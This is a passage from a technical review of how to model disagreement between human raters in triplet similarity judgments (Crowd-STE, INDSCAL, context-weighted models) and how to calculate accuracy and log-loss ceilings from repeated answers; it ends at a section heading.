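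Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved that estimating raters' reliabilities gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming they are equal, as long as at least two raters differ in reliability. The proof assumes that the answers come from a single set of scores and that raters differ only in their noise.

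### Crowd-STE and Crowd-tSTE

Li, Endo and Kashima, in *Label Aggregation for Crowdsourced Triplet Similarity Comparisons*, brought rater reliability to triplets. They call it worker ability, and they add a list of numbers $h$ for each object to represent its difficulty. Similarity is calculated with one of two kernels, which are functions that turn a distance into a similarity. Crowd-STE uses

$$K_{ab} = \exp\!\left[-w_r\,(h_a \cdot h_b)\,D_b\right]$$

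and Crowd-tSTE uses

$$K_{ab} = \left(1 + \frac{w_r\,(h_a \cdot h_b)\,D_b}{\alpha}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$$

The probability of choosing *b* is $K_{ab}/(K_{ab}+K_{ac})$. Leaving out $w_r$ and the difficulty term gives ordinary STE and t-STE. The researchers also tried replacing each rater's single number with a matrix, which can stretch and rotate the map. They fitted the model by minimising the log loss over individual answers plus penalties on the squared coordinates, abilities and difficulties. The penalties also determine how scale is divided between the map and the abilities.

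The difficulty term can change which answer the model favours, as well as how confident it is. For example, if *b* and *c* have squared distances of 1 and 2 from the anchor, but the products of the difficulties are 3 and 1, the model treats *b* as the more distant option even though *b* is closer to the anchor. An improvement from adding the term may therefore come from a more flexible notion of distance and have little to do with hard questions.

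For their tests, the researchers used 50 photographs of food (bread, dessert, meat, soup, and vegetables or fruit) and 50 of scenes (coasts, forests, highways, open country and streets), with ten in each category. For each set, they drew 20,000 of the 58,800 possible anchored triplets and collected 20 answers per triplet on Lancers, a crowdsourcing platform. The resulting 400,000 answers per dataset came from 433 workers for Food and 528 for Scene. Each worker gave between 50 and 19,950 answers.

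They trained on 5%, 10% or 20% of the triplets, usually with five answers to each, and set the number of dimensions to ten. For each condition, they chose the version of their model that was most accurate on separate validation data. They measured how often the map agrees with the majority of all 20 answers, and how often it places two pictures from the same category closer together than two from different categories. The table shows the accuracy without and with the additional parameters, averaged over ten trials.

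| Measure, dataset and kernel | 5% of triplets | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Food, STE | 0.792 → 0.817 | 0.828 → 0.849 | 0.848 → 0.863 |
| Majority, Food, t-STE | 0.769 → 0.816 | 0.817 → 0.853 | 0.844 → 0.873 |
| Majority, Scene, STE | 0.783 → 0.817 | 0.820 → 0.838 | 0.840 → 0.857 |
| Majority, Scene, t-STE | 0.751 → 0.812 | 0.810 → 0.844 | 0.835 → 0.858 |
| Category, Food, STE | 0.870 → 0.893 | 0.902 → 0.916 | 0.918 → 0.913 |
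| Category, Food, t-STE | 0.840 → 0.883 | 0.894 → 0.912 | 0.919 → 0.918 |
| Category, Scene, STE | 0.853 → 0.908 | 0.898 → 0.917 | 0.922 → 0.931 |
| Category, Scene, t-STE | 0.817 → 0.890 | 0.883 → 0.920 | 0.918 → 0.927 |

The largest gains, of six to seven points, came with t-STE on 5% of the Scene triplets. The gains shrank as the number of triplets grew, and with 20% of the Food triplets the extra parameters slightly lowered category accuracy. The two Food results are exceptions to Li, Endo and Kashima's claim that their approach always outperforms the baselines, though both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

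They also varied the number of answers per triplet, keeping 10% of the triplets. Going from three answers to ten nearly removed the gain in category accuracy for STE on Food (0.910 → 0.911). The gain on the majority measure did not shrink in the same way, and stayed at a little over two points for STE on Food. Crowd-STE with five answers per triplet also did better on that measure than plain STE with ten (0.849 against 0.839 on Food), so modelling the raters improved it more than doubling the number of answers did.

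The selected model always included worker ability, as a single number instead of a matrix. The researchers take this to mean that abilities in these datasets are not very complex. An equally good explanation is that there was too little data to fit anything more complex. With 5% of the triplets, there were only 5,000 training answers, or roughly ten per worker, and a matrix for ten dimensions has 100 entries. The researchers did not try the intermediate option of one weight per dimension.

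Both measures use a single correct answer for each question. They show that discounting some raters helps recover the majority view, but they cannot show whether the model better predicts what a particular rater will say.

### How a minority comes to look unreliable

A rater's reliability number measures how well their answers agree with the map, not how consistent they are. Suppose most raters judge the pictures by what they show, a minority judges them by colour, and both groups apply their rule perfectly. The map follows the majority. If the two rules lead to different answers on half the questions, and the gaps are all about the same size, the best-fitting reliability for a member of the minority is zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random. If the answers differ on 30% of the questions, with gaps of 1, the reliability is about 0.85.

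The fitting procedure makes this worse. When a rater's answers contradict the map, the procedure lowers their reliability and gives their answers less weight. The map then moves closer to the majority's answers, so the minority's answers contradict it even more. At a reliability of zero, the minority's answers have no influence, as if the researchers had excluded these people.

A rater whose disagreement exceeds 50% has a negative reliability. Jin and colleagues call such raters "adversarial" and describe them as trying to reverse the true ranking. Their model fits the answers equally well if the sign of every score and every reliability is reversed, so it cannot determine which side is right. Jin and colleagues therefore start with all reliabilities positive, assuming that most raters can be trusted. In one simulation with few comparisons and a third of the raters adversarial, the average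 τ was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.38. About six reversed rankings in 100 runs would produce those figures.

These methods were designed for questions with a correct answer. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) review many of them in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, including weighted voting and the Dawid–Skene model from the 1970s, which estimates how often each rater gives one label when another is the true one. They point out that subjective tasks, such as judging art or sentiment, may not have a well-defined true answer. Jin and colleagues chose country populations for their experiment partly because film rankings depend on personal taste. Xie and colleagues apply their method to couriers' judgments of how hard delivery routes are, and assume that the couriers disagree because they differ in expertise, not preference. That assumption is reasonable for delivery routes,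 but much less so for similarity judgments, such as whether a mallet is more like a chainsaw or a tambourine.

Researchers can check whether the raters with low reliabilities agree with one another. Two random clickers agree on half of their shared triplets, while two people who both judge by colour will agree on most of them. The Food and Scene datasets would suit this check well because they have 20 answers per triplet. Repeated answers from the same person would also help.

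### A set of weights for each rater

A model can describe the people who judge by colour if it gives each rater a weight for every dimension:

$$D_b^{(r)} = \sum_f w_{rf}\,(x_{af} - x_{bf})^2$$

Suppose *a* differs from *b* by (1, 0) and from *c* by (0, 1.2). With equal weights of 1, the squared distances are 1 and 1.44, so *b* is closer, and STE gives a probability of 0.61 that the rater chooses it. For a rater with weights of 2 and 0.5, the squared distances are 2 and 0.72, so *c* is closer, and the probability of choosing it is 0.78. A different positive reliability could not reverse which item is closer, because reliability multiplies both distances by the same number.

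This is the model behind INDSCAL, or individual-differences scaling, which J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced in 1970. INDSCAL takes a separate table of dissimilarities for each person and finds one set of points for the whole group and a set of weights for each person. Each person's map is then the shared map stretched or squeezed along the same axes. If some people have relatively more weight on one axis and others on another, the axes can no longer be rotated freely. Differences between people can thus fix the axes, whereas SPoSE fixes them with non-negative values and a penalty. As with reliabilities, the analyst has to choose a scale, here one for each dimension. A later model, IDIOSCAL, also allows each person to rotate the axes.

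Both methods need many judgements from each person. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Hiroshi Higashi reduced the number needed by first learning how people tend to differ. A neural network takes a few of one person's answers and produces four numbers that describe the person, and a second network turns these into positive weights on eight shared dimensions. Twenty triplets would be too few to estimate eight weights from scratch, but they can be enough to estimate where someone falls within the patterns of difference learned from hundreds of other people.

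Higashi tested this on 504 people who had answered odd-one-out questions about 56 faces. For people whose answers were not used in training, a shared model was 58.8% accurate, and adapting it to each person with 20 of their triplets raised accuracy to 65.0%. On faces that were new to both the model and the person, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.9%. In a related set of face triplets with 24 answers each, the individual model predicted a person's answers better than the majority vote of the other 23 people did, so knowing who is answering can raise the limit on accuracy.

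How much personal weights help depends on the people and the objects. In another collection of triplets, about 100 faces, raters agreed closely, and personal weights added at most one point.

Higashi also compared simple weights with a model that lets each person transform the dimensions freely, as IDIOSCAL does. The freer model made almost no difference for the face triplets, so there is little reason to fit a full matrix for each rater. This result does not prove that people share the same axes, because the simpler model also learns its axes from the data and can account for some of the differences that way.

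### Groups of raters and several maps

Raters may fall into a few camps. A mixture model gives each camp its own map and estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each camp. Suppose 70% of raters prefer associations, such as candle and candlelight, 30% prefer objects of the same type, such as candle and lamp, and both groups follow their preference 95% of the time. A rater who answers "lamp" then has an 89% chance of belonging to the smaller camp, and a second answer of the same kind raises this to over 99%. After the first answer, the model predicts an 85% chance that the rater will side with the smaller camp on a similar question, compared with 32% for a rater who has not yet answered any questions.

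Only questions on which the groups disagree provide this information. If everybody agrees on nine questions in ten, about two of a person's 20 answers will be useful.

A person can also change criterion from one question to the next. Multiview triplet embedding, which Ehsan Amid and Antti Ukkonen published in 2015, fits several maps at once and assigns each answer to the map that suits it. One map might capture colour and another shape. The method can be used on old datasets that don't record who gave which answer. However, a contradictory answer can always be assigned to a different map, so a good fit to the training answers is weak evidence for the model. Nobody knows in advance which map a rater will use for a new question, so a fair test has to average the predictions over the maps.

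Distinct groups may also be less common than they seem. Higashi found that 28% of 553 people rating artworks leaned the opposite way from the population on a dimension running roughly from abstract to figurative. The ratings suggested one broad, single-peaked distribution that extended past zero, rather than two separate groups. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same works, the differences between people were much smaller, so the size of the minority depended on who was asked.

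These ratings measured how much people liked the art, so they do not carry over directly to similarity. Someone can prefer abstract to figurative art, but it would be odd to find two pictures more similar because one is abstract and the other is not. Dividing a continuous range into two or three groups would still be misleading for similarity. Grouping people by demographics is not an easy alternative, because in the face-similarity data, the four numbers that described a rater's judgements barely predicted the rater's race, region of ancestry, sex or age.

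### When the context changes the answer

Changing the question can also change the answers, even if the raters are the same. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky argued against representing similarity as distance on a map. In one of his demonstrations, people chose which country was most similar to Austria. They chose Sweden most often when the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, but Hungary most often when Norway replaced Poland. On a fixed map, changing the third country cannot change whether Sweden or Hungary is closer to Austria.

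Tversky also objected that distance is the same in both directions, while similarity is not always. Anchored triplets can reveal this asymmetry. Suppose *a* and *b* share a colour, *b* and *c* share a shape, and *c* and *a* share a use. If each anchor draws attention to a different property, people may match *a* with *b*, *b* with *c*, and *c* with *a*. No single map fits all three answers, because the distance *ab* would have to be shorter than *ac*, *ac* shorter than *bc*, and *bc* shorter than *ab*. Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead, weighing the features two objects share against those only one of them has.

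Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances work well if the weights on the dimensions can change with the context. This is the INDSCAL formula with a set of weights for each context instead of each person. Including Poland among the options might draw attention to politics, while including Norway might draw attention to geography. Changing the weights can also account for the three answers above, if most of the weight is on colour when the anchor is *a*, on shape when it is *b* and on use when it is *c*.

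I would not call this a complete answer to Tversky, because weights chosen after seeing the data can explain almost any pattern.

 A stronger version needs a rule that predicts the weights before people answer.

Instructions are the easiest part of the context to control. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups of students judged the same objects under different instructions. Students who were asked which items go together in the real world were shown an example that paired a chick with a tractor, because both belong on a farm, and were warned not to pair the chick with a parrot. Changing the instructions affected the pattern of answers much more than showing words instead of photographs did. All the students came from one university, so the instructions are a better explanation for the difference than who was in each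 group. The researchers also trained participants with feedback, which probably made the groups more distinct than instructions alone would have.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, trained a model to predict the weights from a context image. They used data from Roads and Love, in which people saw a screen of pictures and picked the two most similar to a central one. They turned each screen into six odd-one-out questions by combining the two chosen pictures with each of the six others in turn. The central picture was the context, and the unchosen picture counted as the odd one out. They removed questions with two pictures of the same class, which left about a million for training and 125,710 for testing. They kept all the questions from one screen in the same set.

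The model works in four steps.

1. A pretrained vision network turns each picture into 768 numbers.
2. A learned transformation, the same for every context, adjusts the numbers for the three pictures.
3. A further layer turns the context picture's numbers into a matrix, which reduces each of the three pictures to 16 or 32 numbers and so emphasises some properties over others.
4. The model takes dot products between the results and applies the softmax to the three pairs.

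In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, leaving two vehicles. With a deer as context, it picks the canoe, as the human rater did.

Born and colleagues tested three vision networks, each in its original form and in a version that several of the team had earlier adjusted to match human similarity judgements.

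| Vision network | Unmodified | Fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added between 6.7 and 10 percentage points to the fixed transformation. (The "up to 15%" in the abstract is a relative improvement, so it looks larger.)

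The comparison puts the models without context at a disadvantage, because the context was part of the question people answered. People had chosen the pictures most similar to the deer, but the models without context were not given the deer. A model with fixed similarities could also use the deer, by picking the picture least similar to it as the odd one out. The researchers did not include that baseline, so the gain shows that context matters but not how much of the benefit comes from changing the weights. Each screen also had only one rater, so we can't tell a context effect from a personal one on any particular screen.

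### What each model needs from the data

| Model | What the answers must include |
|---|---|
| One map, one noise level | Enough answers to fit the map; rater identities are unnecessary |
| Reliability per rater | Rater identities; an average of about ten answers each already helped on Food and Scene |
| Dimension weights per rater | Rater identities; about 20 answers each if the model has learned from hundreds of other people, and many more otherwise |
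| Groups of raters | Rater identities, and several answers from each person on questions that divide the groups |
| Several maps, chosen answer by answer | Enough answers to fit every map; rater identities are unnecessary |
| Weights per context | The same objects with different anchors, third objects or instructions |

To separate the effects of rater and context, several people need to answer in the same context, and each person needs to answer in several contexts.

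Researchers can compare these models by estimating each person's parameters from some of their answers and calculating the log loss on the rest. Scoring against the majority answer would favour a model that fits the majority, even if it predicts the minority's answers badly.

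## Calculating the highest accuracy that disagreement allows

The noise ceiling for accuracy is the share of individual answers that a model would predict correctly if its choice probabilities were all exactly right. Even that model would get many answers wrong. Researchers can calculate the ceiling from the choice probabilities alone, without fitting a model.

### From one question to a whole test

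For a question with *K* possible answers, let $p_k$ be the choice probability of answer *k*. A model that always predicts *k* matches a randomly drawn rater's answer with probability $p_k$. The best fixed prediction is therefore the majority answer, and its accuracy is the largest choice probability, $p_{\max}$.

Varying the prediction at random cannot improve on this. If the model predicts answer *k* with probability $q_k$, its expected accuracy is

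$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k \;\le\; p_{\max}\sum_k q_k \;=\; p_{\max}$$

On a test of *N* questions, a predictor can make the best choice for each one separately. The highest expected accuracy is the average of the largest choice probabilities:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k\, p_{ik}$$

Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate this with two odd-one-out questions. On the first, raters split 20%, 30% and 50% between the three objects, so the best prediction is right 50% of the time. On the second, they split 10%, 80% and 10%, so the best prediction is right 80% of the time. The highest possible accuracy on a test made of these two questions is the average of the two, 65%.

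Machine-learning researchers call the remaining error, 1 − *C*, the Bayes error. For two options, it is the average of the smaller choice probability. This formula does not involve a classifier, so *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses it to estimate the error directly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the version for any number of options. Both formulas need the true choice probabilities, and estimating them from a few repeats makes the ceiling look too high.

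*C* limits every predictor, including a lookup table that lists the majority answer to each question, but an embedding may be unable to reach it. Suppose people match *a* with *b*, *b* with *c*, and *c* with *a*, each time by 80 to 20. *C* is then 80% for these three questions, but no single map of distances can predict all three majority answers. However many answers are collected, the best it can do is two out of three, for an accuracy of (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60%.

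### Agreement between raters is a different number

A model's accuracy can exceed 58% even when two people agree only 58% of the time. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen list 20 language-processing systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between the people who had labelled the data. They also looked for the origin of the idea that a model can't be expected to exceed human agreement. They quote six papers that state it outright, but none of these cites a source, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

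The accuracy formula above shows why the reasoning fails. A model that answers like one randomly drawn rater picks each answer in the same proportion as the raters, so $q_k = p_k$ and its accuracy is $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is the pairwise agreement. Such a model sometimes gives the minority answer, which makes it less accurate than a model that always gives the majority answer.

In the example with two odd-one-out questions, agreement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 38% on the first and 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 66% on the second. The average is 52%, 13 points below the ceiling.

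Some of the 20 systems are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because Boguslav and Cohen mostly compare F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with agreement figures that often subtract the agreement expected by chance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for both. They drew numbers from a standard normal distribution and simulated two annotators who sorted them into two classes, each independently putting the number *x* into class 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, who reached 0.58 against each other.

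These scores are about what the formulas predict. Averaged over the normal distribution, pairwise agreement is 59% and the highest possible accuracy is 67.5%, so the model could hardly have been more accurate.

Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for using class 1. This increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model could score below the agreement between annotators when it lacked a variable they were using, especially if its predictions were also random. Most older models lacked much of what people knew and did score below that agreement, which may be why the idea that it limits a model's score lasted so long.

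Richie and colleagues also list the 2020 paper on THINGS by Hebart, Zheng and colleagues among those that treat agreement as the limit. This seems to be a mistake, because the later THINGS paper defines the ceiling as the average share of the most consistent answer, which is an estimate of *C*.

The answers about wood veneers provide a real case of a model that beats the agreement between raters. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, four answers to each of 1,218 triplets were unanimous on 569, split 3–1 on 439 and split 2–2 on 210. A 3–1 split contains six pairs of answers, three of which match, and a 2–2 split contains two matching pairs. Pairwise agreement is therefore

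$$\frac{569 \times 1 + 439 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 210 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{1218} \approx 70.5\%$$

The embedding predicted 76.9% of the test answers, so 70.5% cannot be the highest possible accuracy.

### What agreement reveals about the ceiling

Agreement is still informative, because it limits the range in which the ceiling can lie. For a question with two options, let *p* be the larger choice probability and let *m* = 2*p* − 1 be the majority's margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous answer. The best accuracy on the question is (1 + *m*)/2, and the agreement is

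$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1+m^2}{2}$$

Averaging over all the questions gives *C* and the overall agreement *A*:

$$2C - 1 = \text{mean of } m, \qquad 2A - 1 = \text{mean of } m^2$$

Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, *m*² is never larger than *m*, so *A* ≤ *C*. *A* and *C* are equal only if every *m* is 0 or 1, meaning that raters are evenly split or unanimous on every question.

For the upper limit, the mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean, because the difference between them is a variance. So (2*C* − 1)² ≤ 2*A* − 1, and

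$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling reaches the upper limit only if the variance is zero, which means that every question has the same margin.

Tamuz and colleagues report the agreement between online workers for three kinds of pictures, and the inequality turns each figure into a range.

| Pictures | Pairwise agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
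|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Floor tiles | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| Neckties | 68% | 68% | 80% |

The agreement figure alone does not determine where a ceiling lies within its range, and the three ranges overlap so much that the letters could have the highest ceiling. Sampling error widens the ranges. The 58% figure for letters has a margin of two points either way, so their ceiling could be anywhere from 56% to 72%.

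The 75/25 split that Tamuz and colleagues mistakenly inferred from the 58% would put the ceiling at 75%, outside even the wider range.

For odd-one-out questions, the lower limit is the same and the upper limit becomes

$$C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{6A-2}}{3}$$

The ceiling reaches this limit when people's answers split in the same proportions on every question and the two less popular answers are equally common. In the example with 52% agreement, the limit is 68.6% and the ceiling is 65%.

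### Predicting a person, a majority or a probability

So far the target has been the answer of one randomly drawn rater. Inoshita distinguishes this target from two others, the majority vote of the raters who happened to answer and the choice probabilities. Each target has a different limit, so a score on one target should be compared with the limit for that target.

Suppose that a question splits 70/30 in the population and a model knows this.

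| Target | Best prediction | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's answer | The majority answer | 70% |
| Most frequent answer among 5 raters | The majority answer | 84% |
| Most frequent answer among 25 raters | The majority answer | 98% |
| Majority answer in the population | The majority answer | 100% |
| Choice probabilities | 0.7 and 0.3 | An exact match |

The model gives the same prediction in the first four rows, and only the target changes. With five raters, the minority answer still wins the vote about 16% of the time. The highest expected accuracy against five-rater votes is therefore about 84%, which is more than any model could be expected to reach against single answers.

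The target doesn't have to come from the raters. One of the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected detects lies in recordings from real trials, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Disagreement between people limits how well any system can predict their judgments of a recording, but not how well it can tell whether the speaker was lying.

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the average rating as the target and correlation as the score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two limits on this score. The first is the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the other raters, which the paper treats as human-level performance. The second is the score of an ideal model that predicts each item's true average, without the noise in a single person's ratings.

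The gap between them can be large. Suppose that the true averages vary across items with a variance of 1, and that each rating adds independent noise, also with a variance of 1. With five raters, the average of the other four has a variance of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, and a single rater's answers have a variance of 2. The typical rater's correlation with that average is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.25}} \approx 0.63$$

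The ideal model's predictions have a variance of only 1, so its correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. A model could therefore do far better than a typical rater and still fall well below the limit.

### The lowest possible log loss

Log loss, unlike accuracy, takes into account how confident a model is. The lowest possible log loss is the entropy of the answers.

If a model gives answer *k* the probability $q_k$, its expected log loss on the question is

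$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the raters'. It is never negative. To prove this, use the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1 for any positive *x*:

$$\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}-1\right) \;=\; \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k \;=\; 0$$

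The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence. The two sides are equal only if every $q_k$ equals $p_k$, so the model reaches the floor only by giving the right probabilities. Jain and colleagues split the expected loss on a triplet in the same way. Muttenthaler and colleagues score their models on both accuracy and the divergence. The divergence excludes the entropy, so its best possible value is zero.

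The entropies of the two odd-one-out questions are 1.03 and 0.64, so the lowest expected log loss on the test is their average, 0.83. A model that gives each object a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.10 on any question.

One set of questions can have higher accuracy than another but worse log loss. Both rows of the next table have pairwise agreement of 58%.

| How raters split | Accuracy ceiling | Log loss floor |
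|---|---|---|
| 70/30 on every question | 70% | 0.61 |
| Unanimous on 16% of questions, 50/50 on the rest | 58% | 0.58 |

The second set is harder to predict if the score is accuracy. If the score is log loss, it is slightly easier, because a model can be completely certain of the unanimous answers. Calling a dataset "60% predictable" therefore makes little sense without naming the score.

There is even a score for which pairwise agreement does set the limit. The Brier score gives the answer that occurred a value of 1 and the other answers a value of 0, then adds up the squared differences from the model's probabilities. Its lowest expected value is

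$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

which is the probability that two raters disagree. In both rows of the table it is 0.42.

Entropy also limits accuracy, through a result called Fano's inequality. If *e* is a predictor's error rate on a question with *K* options, *H* is the question's entropy in bits and *h*(*e*) is the entropy of an *e* to 1 − *e* split, then

$$H \;\le\; h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

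Fano's inequality gives the exact minimum error rate only when the less popular answers are all equally likely. For the split (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), it gives the true minimum of 20%. For (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), *H* is 1.485 bits and the inequality requires an error rate of at least 48.6%, while the true minimum is 50%. Anyone who has the choice probabilities can calculate the accuracy ceiling exactly without Fano's inequality, so Inoshita uses the exact formula as the main limit for individual answers.

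### Accuracy on answers before they were flipped

Some simulations start with a correct answer to every triplet and then flip a random share of the answers to imitate noise. A model's score against these noisy answers understates how often it is correct, but this is easy to adjust for if the flips are independent of the model's mistakes.

Let *e* be the flip rate, *a* the model's accuracy on the unflipped answers and *s* its score on the flipped ones. A prediction matches a flipped dataset in two ways. Either it was correct and the answer did not flip, or it was wrong and the answer did flip. So

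$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

If 30% of the answers flipped and the model scored 66%, it matched (0.66 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 90% of the original answers, before any flipped. A perfect model would have scored 70%, the ceiling 1 − *e*.

Small errors in *e* can cause larger errors in *a*. If the flip rate were 28% instead of 30%, the same score would imply an accuracy of 86%, and at 32% it would imply 94%. At a flip rate of 50%, the score is 50% whatever the accuracy, so *a* can't be calculated from it.

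The formula also works only if the flip rate is the same on every question, or at least unrelated to which questions the model gets right. Suppose answers flip 10% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 50% of the time on a hard half, for an average of 30%. A model that is right on all the easy questions and half of the hard ones scores 70%. The formula gives 100%, although the model's true accuracy is 75%.

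People probably do flip their answers more often on hard questions. In its simulations, *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli* added noise to distances instead of flipping answers at a fixed rate, so near-ties changed most often. The true distances were known, so it did not need the formula. For each dataset, it took an extra 10,000 triplets and approximated the ceiling from the share of answers that the noise had made inconsistent with the true distances.

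With real raters, nobody observes the unflipped answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proposes a way to certify a model in this case and shows that accuracy against aggregated human answers can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the true ones. In the flip formula, too, *s* is a lower bound on *a* when *a* is above 50% and *e* is below 50%. The two are equal only if there are no flips.

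This calculation assumes that a correct answer exists. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers assume this too readily, since labels can also differ because a task is subjective or has several plausible answers. When people were asked whether a mallet is closer to a chainsaw or a tambourine, for example, the 5 who chose tambourine did not make an error. The formula can still be useful for such questions, but *a* has to mean the share of majority answers that the model predicts, and *e* the size of the minority.

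### The ceiling depends on what the predictor knows

As with the candle question, the same split can arise because raters consistently disagree with each other or because each rater's own answer varies. The accuracy ceiling is the same in both cases for a predictor given only the question, but it differs for one also given how each rater tends to answer.

| What the raters do | Ceiling from the question alone | Ceiling from the question and the rater |
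|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose one answer, 40% always choose the other | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses the first answer 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |

A predictor that is given a rater's identification number can reach 100% only if it has also learned that rater's preference, for instance with one of the models that give each rater their own weights.

Extra information of any kind can never lower the ceiling. Let *z* stand for the information, such as who the rater is, and let $w_z$ be the probability of each value. The overall choice probability of an answer is a weighted average of its choice probabilities given *z*:

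$$p_k = \sum_z w_z\, p_{k|z}$$

For each *z*, the probability $p_{k|z}$ is at most the largest one for that *z*. This is true for every answer *k*, including the overall majority answer, so

$$\max_k\, p_k \;\le\; \sum_z w_z \max_j\, p_{j|z}$$

The left side is the ceiling without the extra information, and the right side is the ceiling with it. The inequality still holds after averaging over questions. Intuitively, a predictor can always ignore the extra information and do as well as before. For the same reason, extra information never raises the lowest achievable log loss.

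The two sides are equal when one answer is the best prediction for every value of *z*. Suppose that half of the raters choose candlelight 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time. The overall split is 70/30, and knowing the rater leaves the highest possible accuracy at 70%, because candlelight is still as good a prediction as any for both halves. But the lowest possible log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.51, because the predictor can now give candlelight a probability of 90% for the first half and 50% for the second. Accuracy for the second half is limited to 50%, so the guarantee applies to the average over raters, not to each one.

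Hebart and colleagues measured accuracy ceilings for THINGS of about 68% across different people and 86.3% within the same person, so knowing who the rater is may allow much more accurate predictions.

Memory may have inflated the 86.3%, but it could also understate the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues describe it as the consistency of people's repeated answers. If that means the share of second answers that matched the first, it measures how often people agree with themselves, and the upper limit for three options allows a ceiling of up to 93%. The ceiling can be higher than self-agreement because a predictor based on a person's choice probabilities could be more accurate than one that copied the person's last answer.

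A team including Hashimoto and Bernstein developed disagreement deconvolution, which estimates how consistently each rater answers and uses this to separate stable opinions from noise. In the table above, it should attribute the first row's 60/40 split to differing opinions and the second row's to noise.

The inequality also applies to information about the question. Born and colleagues gave one model a picture of a deer as context and withheld it from the others, so the ceiling for the others was no higher than the ceiling for that model. Inoshita notes that choice probabilities are defined relative to a population of raters, a set of instructions, a context and a list of permitted answers. The proof compares predictors of the same answers, so it does not apply when any of these change. Asking people which objects look alike instead of which are similar may raise or lower the ceiling, and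 finding out which would require collecting new answers.

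## Estimating the ceiling from repeated answers

Researchers do not know the true choice probabilities, so they estimate them by asking several people the same question. Using the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities overstates the ceiling, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. Another simple method understates it, so the two together give a range.

### From repeats to a range

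1. Draw questions at random from the same pool as the questions in the model's test.
2. Collect answers to each question from several people, none of whom answers it twice.
3. For each question, find the share of answers that went to the most popular option, and average these shares over the questions. This estimate tends to be too high.
4. Predict each answer from the majority of the other answers to the same question, breaking ties at random, and count how often the prediction is right. This estimate tends to be too low.
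5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on resampled questions and raters to see how much the results vary.

The ceiling depends heavily on which questions are asked. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked groups of ten people which of two sentences they were more likely to come across. At least nine of the ten people agreed on 52% of the pairs when the researchers paired natural sentences at random, but on 37% when the researchers chose pairs on which two language models disagreed. A ceiling measured on the random pairs would have been too high for the pairs on which the models disagreed.

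Resampling means drawing the same number of questions, or raters, from the data with replacement and recalculating the estimate, usually a thousand times or more. Resampling raters shows how much the result might change with new people, and resampling questions shows the same for new questions. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, Tan and Deng (2026) compared models with the brain activity of people looking at street scenes. One model beat another convincingly across participants (p = 0.008) but not when they resampled the scenes (p = 0.13).

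A resampled dataset contains some raters more than once, and a rater's copy predicts that rater perfectly, so step 4 has to leave out all copies of the person it is predicting. Copies also make the shares more uneven. If four answers split 2–2, resampling them gives an average largest share of 69% instead of 50%. The resamples therefore estimate the interval's width better than its centre.

### Why one estimate is too high and the other too low

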